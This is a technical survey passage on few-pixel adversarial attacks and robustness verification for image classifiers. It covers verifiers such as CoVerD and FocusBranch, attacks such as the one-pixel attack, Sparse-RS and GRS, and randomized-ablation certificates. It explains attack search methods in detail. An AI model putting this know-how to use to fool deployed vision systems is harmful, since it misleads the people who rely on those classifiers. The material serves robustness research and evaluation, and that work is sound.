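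The all-black image gets the label "unguarded". To change the label, an adversary must whiten at least one end of every corridor, so the minimal budget equals the smallest number of guards. Shades of grey don't help, because a corridor with two unchanged ends still contributes 1. A program that quickly found the minimal budget for every ReLU network would therefore also solve the guard problem quickly.

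NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, images and budgets, so a network trained on digits may still be easy to check, and small values of k may still allow quick answers. For black-and-white images and any fixed k, trying every set of up to k pixels takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with k, and the method soon becomes too slow to use.

An adversarial example is a short proof that an image is vulnerable, but nobody knows of an equally short kind of proof that works for every safe image. Barceló and colleagues show that safety is hard to establish even when the adversary may change only a given set of pixels.

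### Circuits that answer for every image

Shi and colleagues did the slow computation in advance by converting small binary networks, whose units have only two possible outputs, into ordered binary decision diagrams or related circuits. An ordered diagram tests the pixels in the same order along every route. Once the circuit exists, a computer can quickly find one image's minimal budget, and it can also count how many images have each minimal budget.

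That is how they obtained exact averages over all 2^256 possible images for their two digit networks.

If common beliefs about computation are right, the conversion cannot be fast for every network. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the images that receive a given label takes polynomial time for free diagrams, but is as hard for perceptrons as for multilayer networks. A fast general conversion would make counting fast for those networks too. The approach therefore works for small black-and-white images and certain networks, while for ordinary networks researchers check one image at a time.

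### Covering many sets of pixels at once

An MNIST image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels, 2.4 trillion sets of five and 320 trillion sets of six. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which one check took about 16 milliseconds. At that speed, eight graphics processors would need about a year to check every set of four pixels in one image, and about 150 years to check every set of five.

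Their verifier, CoVerD, and its 2023 predecessor, Calzone, save time by checking larger sets of pixels. If the label stays the same whatever values 34 particular pixels take, it also stays the same when an adversary changes any four of them. One successful check of 34 pixels therefore covers 46,376 sets of four.

The blocks must between them contain every set that the adversary could choose. A collection with this property is a covering design. The best-known small example is the Fano plane, which covers all 21 pairs of seven pixels with seven blocks of three:

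{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

The seven blocks contain three pairs each, 21 in total, so every pair appears exactly once and fewer than seven triples could not cover them all.

Suppose the adversary may change two of the seven pixels, and six of the blocks pass but {2,4,6} fails. The verifier splits the failed block into {2,4}, {2,6} and {4,6} and checks each pair. If {2,4} and {4,6} pass and {2,6} fails, an exact solver examines {2,6}. It either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists, in which case the whole image is safe. The verifier has done 11 checks, including the exact one, instead of checking all 21 pairs.

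The quick check on a block bounds each ReLU with straight lines. For example, if the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. Replacing every ReLU with lines like these gives a linear function of the pixels that is never larger than the true margin. If the lowest value of this function over the block is above zero, the block is safe. If it is below zero, the block may still be safe, because the function can be lower than the true margin.

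The exact solver models the network without approximation. It treats each ReLU as a switch that is either on or off and searches the combinations using mixed-integer linear programming. This is much slower, but it makes Calzone and CoVerD complete verifiers.

Larger blocks cover more sets but fail more often. In the run that Shapira and colleagues describe, on an MNIST image with a four-pixel budget, random blocks of 34 pixels passed 94% of the time and blocks of 41 pixels passed 66% of the time. CoVerD could choose between a design with 292,561 blocks of about 34 pixels and one with 137,561 blocks of about 41. It predicted 21 minutes for the first and 28 minutes for the second, because fewer of the smaller blocks would need splitting.

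The verifier selected the smaller blocks and finished in 23.5 minutes on eight processors. It made 659,326 quick checks, or about one for every 24,000 sets of four pixels, and did not have to run the exact solver.

CoVerD improves on Calzone mainly in the designs it uses. Geometry provides designs with very few blocks, such as the Fano plane, but only for certain numbers of points, and none of the useful ones has 784 points. CoVerD takes a design for a larger number of points and deletes the surplus points from every block. For instance, if we keep only pixels 1 to 4 of the Fano plane, we get {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}, plus some single pixels that we can ignore. These four blocks cover all six pairs of the remaining pixels.

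For MNIST with a budget of five pixels, one of CoVerD's designs starts from a geometry with 1,508,598 points and blocks of 88,741 points each. Keeping only 784 of the points reduces the blocks to about 46 pixels on average.

On images that turned out to be safe, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at four pixels and 5.1 times as fast at five. Shapira and colleagues also ran harder tests on three networks at five or six pixels. They took ten images per network, excluded the misclassified ones, and set a limit of five hours per image. CoVerD finished 73% of these cases and left the rest undecided.

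Proving an image safe took much longer than breaking one, because a proof has to cover every set of pixels the budget allows, while a search can stop at the first adversarial example. For an MNIST network at six pixels, safe images took 5.9 million quick checks on average, and vulnerable ones took about 29,000.

### Letting only k pixels vary

The quick check in CoVerD is stricter than necessary because it lets every pixel in a block vary at once, even if the block has 34 pixels and the adversary may change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced it with a check that lets only k pixels in the block vary, where k is the number the adversary may change.

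This step isn't obvious because linear bounds normally apply to convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, and an L0 ball isn't convex. Suppose an image has two black pixels and the adversary may change only one. The adversary can turn either pixel white, but the image halfway between those two results has both pixels mid-grey, so the adversary can't produce it.

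The convex hull of the L0 ball, the smallest convex set that contains it, includes this grey image. But a linear function over the hull always reaches its lowest value at a corner, and the corners are images that the adversary can produce, so the function has the same minimum over the hull as over the ball. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the hull of a greyscale L0 ball consists of the valid images whose changes add up to at most k, where each change is measured as a fraction of the largest possible change in that direction. The top-k rule gives the lowest value of a linear function over this set.

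In their small example, there are three inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the adversary may change two of them. One unit computes a weighted sum that equals 3.95 at the original input, and changing the three inputs can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. The sum's lower bound is −12 if all three inputs vary, but −10.6 if only the two most damaging ones do. Such differences, carried through the rest of the network, raise the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output stays positive.

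Used alone on the whole image, the new bound is too loose for most networks. In one fully connected MNIST network, where every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer, it certified 94 of the 97 images that are safe at one pixel, but in the largest MNIST network it certified none of 94. The bound is much more useful inside CoVerD's blocks, because larger blocks pass verification. On CoVerD's hardest tests, again with five hours per image, it made the verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

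### Naming some of the changed pixels

FocusBranch, the verifier of Deng and colleagues, can also divide the problem by specifying a few pixels that the adversary changes. The other changed pixels can then be anywhere in the picture, whereas the other method confines all the changes to one block.

Suppose the budget is five pixels. One check covers all changes to pixel 1 and up to four other pixels. If it passes, no adversarial example within the budget changes pixel 1. An MNIST image needs 784 such checks, one per pixel. Suppose 764 pass and 20 fail. Any adversarial example within the budget can then change only those 20 pixels, which leaves 15,504 sets of five out of 2.4 trillion. The verifier next checks pairs of pixels, but only the 190 pairs in which both pixels failed alone. It continues with triples and larger sets until everything has passed or only sets of five remain for the exact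 solver.

FocusBranch first samples different kinds of checks to estimate which plan will be fastest. One plan confines all the changes to blocks, as CoVerD does, while others leave some changes free. On fully connected networks at five pixels, FocusBranch used a plan with free changes for 290 of the 367 images it proved safe. On convolutional networks, it did so for only one of 274. Deng and colleagues explain that the linear bounds for convolutional networks depend on only a few pixels, so even a few free changes can do most of the possible damage.

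FocusBranch also runs many checks together on each processor. To separate the effect of this from that of the new way of dividing the problem, Deng and colleagues repeated the harder tests on one processor without running anything in parallel. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch proved 292 cases safe, compared with 197 for CoVerD with the convex-hull bound. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch proved 140 and CoVerD 155. The new way of dividing the problem thus helps with fully connected networks, while most of the gain on convolutional ones comes from better use of the hardware.

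### How many images are safe

The universal claim stands or falls at a budget of one pixel. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report exact one-pixel results from Calzone for the first 100 test images of each of eight networks:

| Images | Networks | Correctly classified | Proved safe at one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 487 | 473 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2 | 169 | 158 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 70 | 61 |

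In 692 of the 726 cases, about 95%, no change to a single pixel alters the label. Each of these cases is a counterexample from a trained network to the universal claim, and most involve networks that classify digits with high accuracy. The targeted claim fails for the same images.

Deng and colleagues report the most extensive counts at larger budgets. They tested eleven networks on 100 images each at budgets of three to six pixels, with a limit of 30 minutes per case. Nine classify MNIST digits and two classify Fashion-MNIST pictures. The networks classified the image correctly in 1,058 of the 1,100 cases.

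The published success rates cover only "candidate instances", the correctly classified images for which neither the σ-zero attack nor a verifier had found an adversarial example within the budget. Images already known to be vulnerable don't count as failures of the verifier, since no program could prove them safe.

FocusBranch proved 87.2% of the 740 candidates at five pixels safe on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The strongest earlier tool, CoVerD with the convex-hull bound, proved 42.5% and 61.4%. The comparison puts CoVerD at some disadvantage, because it had 30 minutes per image and its designers had allowed five hours.

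These percentages are not the share of images that are safe. For that, we have to put the known adversarial examples back:

| Budget | Broken | Proved safe | Undecided | Share with an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 | 11.2% |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 | 19.8% to 20.7% |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 | 30.1% to 39.4% |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 | 38.9% to 65.3% |

The last column gives E(k) for these 1,058 cases. The value is exact at three pixels because every case has an answer. At larger budgets, some cases are undecided, so the column gives a range.

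The table also shows that attacks succeed less often with fewer pixels partly because fewer images are vulnerable, not only because the search is weaker. The number of vulnerable images falls from at least 318 at five pixels to exactly 118 at three. At least 200 images can therefore be attacked with five pixels but not with three, however good the attack is.

### How far the counts generalise

The networks in this table are easier to verify than most. Five of the six fully connected ones were specially trained to resist few-pixel changes. Deng and colleagues note that such training generally makes it easier to prove images safe within the time limit. On the sixth, FocusBranch proved 47 of 68 candidates (69%) safe at five pixels, while the earlier tool proved nine. Results worsen quickly as the budget grows. On one of the clothing networks at six pixels, FocusBranch proved four of 47 candidates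 safe and ran out of time on the other 43.

Colour images are harder still, because changing three pixels means changing nine coordinates. Deng and colleagues tested only ten CIFAR-10 images, at a budget of three pixels. Of the nine that the network classified correctly, four had known adversarial examples, FocusBranch proved four safe, and one remained undecided. They also tested their largest network, an MNIST classifier with 34,688 units, on only ten images at three pixels. Given an hour per image, FocusBranch proved eight of the nine correctly classified images safe. ImageNet photographs have about 64 times as many pixels as MNIST digits, and none of the published tests of these verifiers includes them.

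A proof by computer also depends on the program being correct. Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, a software library that computes similar bounds, out of their comparison because it had reported some images as safe even though other tools had found adversarial examples for them. The mathematics was sound, but the code assumed that every input lies between 0 and 1. Some of the networks take inputs on a different scale, so the library had proved safety against the wrong set of changes.

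## Attack experiments: success rate against the number of pixels

So far, complete verifiers can handle only small networks and small budgets. An attack can run against a network of any size, because it needs to find just one adversarial example per image. Its success rate can fall far short of E(k), the true share of vulnerable images, depending on how well the attack searches.

### The one-pixel attack

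Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tested the smallest budget, k = 1. Their attack uses differential evolution, a general method that improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate here consists of five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. A targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 picture runs as follows:

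1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
2. Create 400 children, each by combining three randomly chosen candidates.
3. Compare each child with its own parent and keep the one that gives the target label the higher probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, stopping early if the target's probability passes 50%.

Each child competes only with its own parent, so the population doesn't quickly collapse onto one pixel. The attack needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it tested between 12,400 and 20,000 altered images on average, about one in a million of the 17 billion images that differ from the original in one pixel.

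Su and colleagues attacked three types of network on the original CIFAR-10 test set and on a version from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests.

| Network | Kaggle, untargeted | Kaggle, targeted | Original, untargeted | Original, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 19.82% | 22.60% | 3.56% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 23.15% | 35.20% | 4.93% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 17.09% | 31.40% | 6.00% |

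Each Kaggle picture was attacked nine times, once for each wrong label, and an untargeted success was counted if any of the nine attacks worked. Multiplying the targeted success rate by nine gives the average number of wrong labels reached per picture, which was between 1.5 and 2.1. The number varied widely between pictures. For one picture of a dog, changing a single pixel was enough to reach any of the nine wrong labels, while the attack could not move many other pictures to any wrong label. Some labels were also easier to reach than others. The attack often changed a cat's label to dog but hardly ever to car.

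The attack reached more labels with larger budgets. On the Kaggle pictures, the targeted success rate was 40.57% at three pixels and 44.00% at five, or about four of the nine labels. The untargeted rates were 86.53% and 86.34%. The two budgets may not be directly comparable, because the paper's text describes both experiments as attacks on AllConv, while the results caption lists the five-pixel one under Network in Network.

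For ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked a network called AlexNet on 150 pictures of 227 by 227 pixels. They searched for changes that would lower the probability of the true label instead of raising that of a target, and succeeded on 16.04% of the pictures. They kept the same population size and number of rounds although these pictures have about 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might well have succeeded on more of them.

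### Why the published one-pixel rates differ

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 68.36% for CIFAR-10, which is the average of the three untargeted Kaggle rates. Surveys also quote 70.97%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. The rates on the original test set were lower, between 22.60% and 35.20%.

The difference is partly due to the images. Kaggle's set contains 300,000 images, including rotated, clipped and blurred copies and some with a few random bad pixels. The networks were more accurate and more confident on the original set, and Su and colleagues suggest that this made it harder to attack.

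In the Kaggle experiment, the researchers attacked every image they sampled, including misclassified ones, and treated the network's own answer as the label to change. In the other experiment, they used only correctly classified images. Misclassified images tend to be easier to flip, as De Palma and colleagues found with digits. The targeted search on the original set was also smaller, with 300 candidates and 50 rounds, and two of the networks had slightly different layers. These differences occurred together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

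The lower rates are the relevant ones for an ordinary test image that the network gets right. At those rates, changing one pixel was enough for about a quarter to a third of the images. Su and colleagues cite an earlier attack that changed 30 to 33 pixels and succeeded on about 98% of images, against two of the same types of network.

To check how much differential evolution contributed, they also tried repainting random pixels in random colours. On the Kaggle pictures, this succeeded on 49.70% of images for AllConv, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG16. With the same budget and network, differential evolution raised the VGG16 rate to 63.53%, close to its rates for the other two. Random repainting alone would therefore have made VGG16 seem by far the most robust of the three.

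### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

The one-pixel attack fixes the budget, whereas *σ-zero* presents an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to each image. It reports the median number of pixels changed, counting a failed search as infinite. Suppose an attack changes 3, 8, 12 and 40 pixels on four images and fails on a fifth. The median is 12 pixels and the success rate at k = 10 is 40%. The mean is infinite, and leaving out the failure would make the attack look stronger than it is.

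A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each k, but the whole run is devoted to flipping the label within k pixels, and this seems to help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares several attacks on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. At 20 pixels, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of the images correctly classified, while a combination of three fixed-budget attacks left 5% to 14%. Part of this gap arises because σ-zero minimises the number of changed coordinates, while the comparison counts changed pixels.

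Some papers report only the average number of changed pixels over a dataset, which can hide images that exceed the budget. Suppose an attack changes 5 pixels in each of eight images and 80 pixels in each of two others. The average is 20 pixels, but with a budget of k = 20, the last two images count as failures.

Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, measured this effect on ImageNet. They studied generators, networks trained to produce altered images in one pass, and tested the images on ten classifiers other than the one used in training. Two generators, GPG and TSAA, changed 11.69% and 10.86% of the pixels on average, and changed more than 10% of the pixels in over 60% of their images.

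When Song and Jung counted only successes in which at most 10% of the pixels had changed, GPG's success rate fell from about 21% to 7.95% and TSAA's from about 16% to 6.41%. Both rates had been above the 13.60% of a gradient-based attack that stayed within the limit on every image, and both were now below it.

An attack can stay within the budget on average and still exceed it on some images. Song and Jung's own method adjusts a generator during training until the average share of pixels it changes is close to 10%. With this adjustment, TSAA changed 9.99% of pixels on average and succeeded on about 27% of the images, but on only 15.72% when the limit applied to each image. These rates are not comparable with those for attacks that freely repaint a few pixels, because a tenth of an ImageNet picture is about 5,000 pixels and these experiments also limited how much each pixel could change.

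### How current attacks search

Every attack with a budget of k pixels has to choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. Current methods differ mainly in whether they use the gradient, which gives how fast the margin changes with each number in the image.

Sparse-RS, the attack of Croce and colleagues, searches at random, without using the gradient. It starts with k random pixels and sets each colour channel of each pixel to 0 or 1 at random. At every step, it swaps some of the chosen pixels for others, gives the new ones random colours, and keeps the result only if the loss falls. For untargeted attacks, the loss is usually the margin. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on, so later steps make finer adjustments.

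On two ordinary ImageNet networks, Sparse-RS raised the error rate to 98.2% and 95.8% by changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture. The best competing attack at that budget, which used gradients, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made one of the networks misclassify every image it had originally classified correctly, after trying an average of 171 altered versions per image (median 25).

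*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) presents a gradient-based attack, sPGD, that gives every pixel a possible colour change and a score, and applies the changes only at the k pixels with the highest scores. Each step uses the gradient to update both the colour changes and the scores. If the set of chosen pixels stays the same for three steps, the attack draws new random scores. One version updates the colours of only the chosen pixels, while another updates the colours of all pixels, so that a pixel already has a promising colour when it enters the set.

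Zhong and Liu combine both versions with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). Each of the three attacks runs for up to 10,000 steps, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. To save time, the later attacks run only on images that the earlier ones failed to break.

σ-zero also uses gradients, but it has to minimise a count, and a count changes in jumps that give a gradient nothing to follow. It therefore replaces the count with a smooth formula in which a change of size d contributes d² / (d² + 0.001). A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, almost a full unit, while a change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. After each step, the attack deletes all changes below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the altered image fools the network and lowers it otherwise, and it keeps the successful image with the fewest changes.

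*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS), which swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does but uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try. It favors adding pixels that the gradient predicts will lower the margin most, and removing those that seem to contribute least. A pixel that scores two standard deviations above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be added as an average one, while for removal the factor is about 7.4. The sign of the gradient determines whether each channel of a new pixel becomes 0 or 1. GRS keeps a swap only if the loss falls. Otherwise, it doesn't try the same pixels again until it has accepted another swap.

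Running the network backwards to get the gradient takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs. By this measure, 10,000 steps of GRS are equivalent to 30,000 ordinary runs, and sAA is equivalent to up to 70,000. GRS was stronger than sAA or within one percentage point of it in 17 of the paper's 18 main comparisons.

### Robust accuracy at several budgets

The same paper reports how many images sAA leaves unbroken at various budgets. The following tables give robust accuracy as a percentage of all test images. A dash means that the paper gives no figure. The CIFAR-10 results come from 1,000 or 2,000 images per entry:

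| CIFAR-10 network | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.7 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Trained against L∞ attacks | 44.3 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 59.7 | 31.3 | 13.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Trained against sPGD (sAT) | 72.9 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 19.5 |
| Trained against sPGD (sTRADES) | – | – | – | 61.3 | – |

For ImageNet, the paper used 1,000 pictures. All the specially trained networks in this table trained against L∞ attacks:

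| ImageNet network | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 17.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, version by Salman and others | 11.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, version by Salman and others | 19.1 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50, version by Wong and others | 16.9 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| XCiT-S12 | 46.1 | 28.4 | 14.7 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network loses almost all its accuracy when an attack can change ten pixels, about 1% of the image. With three pixels, sAA fails on 20.6% of the images.

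The result of 0.0% at 30 pixels means that each of the 1,000 test images is either misclassified from the start or has an adversarial example within 30 pixels. This holds for every image only in this sample of photographs and for this network, and it fails at k = 5 unless the attacks missed adversarial examples for more than half of the images.

Training against L∞ or L2 attacks helps at small pixel budgets on CIFAR-10, but the benefit is mostly gone by 20 or 30 pixels. The benefit of training against sparse attacks continues to larger budgets. To build sAT and sTRADES, Zhong and Liu ran 20 steps of sPGD on each batch of training pictures and trained networks on the results. sAT uses ordinary adversarial training, while sTRADES uses a variant that also trains the network to give similar outputs on the original and altered pictures. Both train with a larger pixel budget than the one used for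 testing. In Zhong and Liu's tests, sAT classified 84.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and sTRADES 89.8%, compared with 93.9% for a standard network. sTRADES therefore resists 20-pixel attacks with a loss of only about four percentage points in accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Small differences in these tables can depend on the attack. At 20 pixels, the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network has slightly higher robust accuracy than the L2-trained one under sAA (6.3% against 4.7%), but lower under GRS (4.6% against 6.4%). If we count an image as broken when either attack succeeds, the networks are practically tied, at 3.8% and 3.9%.

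### When a failed attack proves nothing

Relying on a single attack can be misleading, as the two networks trained against sPGD show. At 20 pixels, sAT classified about 75% of the images correctly under sPGD, and sTRADES classified 81% to 84% correctly, depending on the version of the attack. Under Sparse-RS, accuracy was 35.2% for sAT and 61.4% for sTRADES. sPGD therefore missed adversarial examples for about 40% of the test images on sAT.

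The attacks also disagree about how sAT's robustness depends on the budget:

| Attack on sAT | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sPGD, chosen pixels only | 80.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 72.0 |
| Sparse-RS | 73.0 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 19.5 |

When the budget rises from 5 to 30 pixels, the network's accuracy falls by only about eight points under sPGD but by more than 53 under Sparse-RS. The adversarial examples that Sparse-RS finds are genuine, so sPGD's curve is nearly flat because its search misses many that exist.

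sPGD goes wrong on these networks because it trusts the gradient too much. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but an attack on a pixel budget changes a pixel by as much as the range allows. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the resulting error. If a pixel has C colour channels and λ measures how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes, the predicted effect on the margin can be wrong by up to λC/2. When this exceeds the predicted gain, the gradient cannot guarantee that the change helps at all.

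The paper then compared the gradient's predictions with the true effects of changing single pixels. On sAT and sTRADES, pixels with larger predicted damage tended to do less damage, with rank correlations of −0.24 and −0.17. The predictions can also fail on networks that were not trained against sparse attacks. On one of the ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing one of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the change raised it by 0.020.

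sPGD moves to its next image whether or not the loss has fallen, so nothing stops it from following a bad prediction. GRS checks the loss before it accepts a swap. When the researchers removed this check from GRS, robust accuracy on sTRADES rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, which means that the attack missed about 29% of the test images that it could otherwise break.

PGD0, an older gradient attack, takes a gradient step and then restores all but k pixels to their original values. Zhong and Liu tested two networks that had been trained against PGD0. At 20 pixels, these networks kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy under PGD0, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sAA. Testing them only with PGD0 would have made them seem far more robust than they were.

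Random search can also miss adversarial examples, even with a large pixel budget. On the ImageNet network XCiT, Sparse-RS failed on 34.0% of the images at 100 pixels, while GRS failed on 14.5%. Sparse-RS therefore missed existing examples for at least 19.5% of the images.

GRS also misses some adversarial examples. Over all its CIFAR-10 comparisons with sAA, GRS broke 455 images that sAA missed, and sAA broke 263 that GRS missed. In each of these 718 cases, one attack failed although an adversarial example existed. Longer or repeated searches find more. On sTRADES, an earlier version of GRS left 58.0% of the images unbroken after 10,000 steps and 55.3% after 23,000. Two 10,000-step runs with different random numbers together left 55.8% unbroken.

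### A model with helpful pixels

A simple model in the GRS paper shows how an attack can fail even though an adversarial example exists. Suppose γ of a picture's N pixels are helpful, changing any helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, and changing the others has no effect. The label changes once the adversary changes r helpful pixels.

An adversarial example exists exactly when k is at least r and the picture has at least r helpful pixels, so the minimal budget for such a picture is r. This is the top-k rule with equal drops. If either condition fails, no attack can succeed. If both hold, the open question is how long the attack takes to find an example.

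Now consider a search like Sparse-RS that swaps one pixel at a time. Suppose j of its k chosen pixels are helpful. A random swap improves the set only if it drops an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one, which happens with probability

((k − j) / k) × ((γ − j) / (N − k)).

The average number of steps the search takes to gain one more helpful pixel is the inverse of this number. Adding these averages from j = 0 to r − 1 gives the expected number of steps in the whole search.

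With N = 1,024, k = 20, γ = 50 and r = 10, the search takes about 20 steps to find its first helpful pixel, about 45 to get from the ninth to the tenth, and about 300 in total. A search that accepts every change and gets no useful information from the gradient does far worse, because it doesn't keep the helpful pixels it finds. It has to find ten at once, and the paper's bound allows at most about one success in 70 million steps. Both searches run on the same picture, which has an adversarial example.

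The same formula can separate the two reasons why an attack succeeds less often at smaller budgets. Suppose the picture has only ten helpful pixels and the adversary needs all of them, so that γ = r = 10. If the search starts without any helpful pixels and stops after 10,000 steps, the model predicts:

| Budget k | Does an example exist? | Expected steps without a limit | Share of 10,000-step runs that succeed |
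|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | – | 0% |
| 10 | Yes | 15,700 | 35% |
| 15 | Yes | 5,700 | 92% |
| 20 | Yes | 4,500 | 98% |

Between k = 20 and k = 10, the success rate falls from 98% to 35%, even though an adversarial example exists at every budget in that range. A smaller budget slows the search because most of the chosen pixels already help near the end of the search, and a random swap often removes one of them. At k = 9, the rate falls to zero because no adversarial example exists. One could not tell from the success rates alone where the cause changes.

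Real networks partly fit the model. In the paper, the effect of swapping two pixels correlated with the sum of the effects of adding one and dropping the other, with coefficients between 0.95 and 1.00. But real pixels are not equally helpful, and when two pixels work only in combination, the loss doesn't indicate when the search has found one of them.

We therefore cannot use the model to determine whether a particular surviving image is safe. That requires a proof, such as those that complete verifiers produced for small networks.

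### Whether measured success can fall as the budget grows

Unlike E(k), a measured success rate can fall as the budget grows, because an attack with a larger budget may search differently and miss an example it found with a smaller one.

Su and colleagues' untargeted success rates may include a small case of this, since they fell from 86.53% at three pixels to 86.34% at five. The difference is about one image in a sample of 500, and the two rates can't be compared if they come from different networks. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, success rose with the budget for each attack and network tested at several budgets.

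The success rate is more likely to fall as the budget grows if an attack uses its whole budget whether or not every change helps. Song and Jung took the areas that their adjusted generators had altered and enlarged them with random pixels, using colours that the generator supplied. This lowered the success rate in every run, so the extra changes must have undone some of the useful ones.

Researchers can easily keep the measured success rate from falling as the pixel budget grows by counting each success at every larger budget too, even if the search at that budget fails. Attacks that look for the smallest change do this automatically because they record one pixel count per image.

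## Classifiers with certificates, and what they give up

A complete verifier checks a network as it is and may run out of time before it reaches an answer. Some researchers instead design the classifier so that proving an image safe takes little computation, even when the network inside is large. These classifiers are usually less accurate on unaltered images.

### Voting on mostly blank pictures

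Randomized ablation, the method of Levine and Feizi, turns a single network into a vote. To classify a picture of N pixels:

1. Choose s of the N positions at random, keep those pixels and blank out the rest.
2. Let the network label this copy.
3. Repeat many times and return the label with the most votes.

The network trains on copies of the same kind. It has to distinguish a blank pixel from a black one, so each grey value v enters the network as the pair (v, 1 − v). Black is then (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and blank is (0, 0).

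Suppose an adversary changes k pixels. If a copy keeps none of them, it is identical to a copy of the original picture, and the network gives it the same label. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, s) possible copies, and C(N − k, s) of them miss every changed pixel, so the share of unaffected copies is

C(N − k, s) / C(N, s).

For an MNIST digit with N = 784, s = 45 and k = 8, this share is about 0.62, so the adversary can influence at most 38% of the votes. At worst, all of these votes move from the leading label to a single rival. A label that started with more than 88% still has more than half, so it wins, and the picture has a certificate for eight pixels.

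The required share of votes rises quickly with the budget:

| Budget k | Copies an adversary can affect | Votes needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | impossible |

The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. But it also limits how large a certificate can be. With s = 45 pixels kept, even a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against changes to at most 11 pixels. Keeping fewer pixels raises this limit but gives the network less information. With s = 5, the limit is about 100 pixels, but the classifier gets only 32% of digits right.

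The 88% refers to all possible copies, which are too many to count. Levine and Feizi draw 1,000 copies to find the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share. From that estimate they calculate a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence. If the classifier gives the label to 8,900 of the 10,000 copies, the limit is about 88.5%, enough for a certificate at eight pixels. If it gives the label to 8,800, the limit is about 87.5%, which is too low. Drawing more copies brings the limit closer to the true share, and a stricter confidence level makes a false certificate rarer. Neither affects the 38%, which would remain even if one could count every copy.

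### The cost in accuracy

Certified accuracy at budget k is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for k pixels. The median certified budget is the largest k at which this share is at least half. Levine and Feizi report the following results for different numbers of kept pixels:

| Images | Kept pixels s | Ordinary accuracy | Median certified budget |
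|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

Comparable networks without this protection reach about 99% accuracy on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet. At the settings with the largest median budgets, ablation lowers accuracy by about two percentage points on MNIST and about 15 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

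The median of 16 pixels on ImageNet includes the 39% of pictures that the classifier does not label correctly, which count as failures. Among the correctly classified pictures, the median is 33 pixels, close to the ceiling of 34 for s = 1,000. So the vote is nearly unanimous for many of these pictures, and a better network could hardly improve the certificate for them.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, give certified accuracy at each small budget, using 500 test images from each collection and a confidence level of 99.9%:

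| Images | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, s = 50 | 74.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
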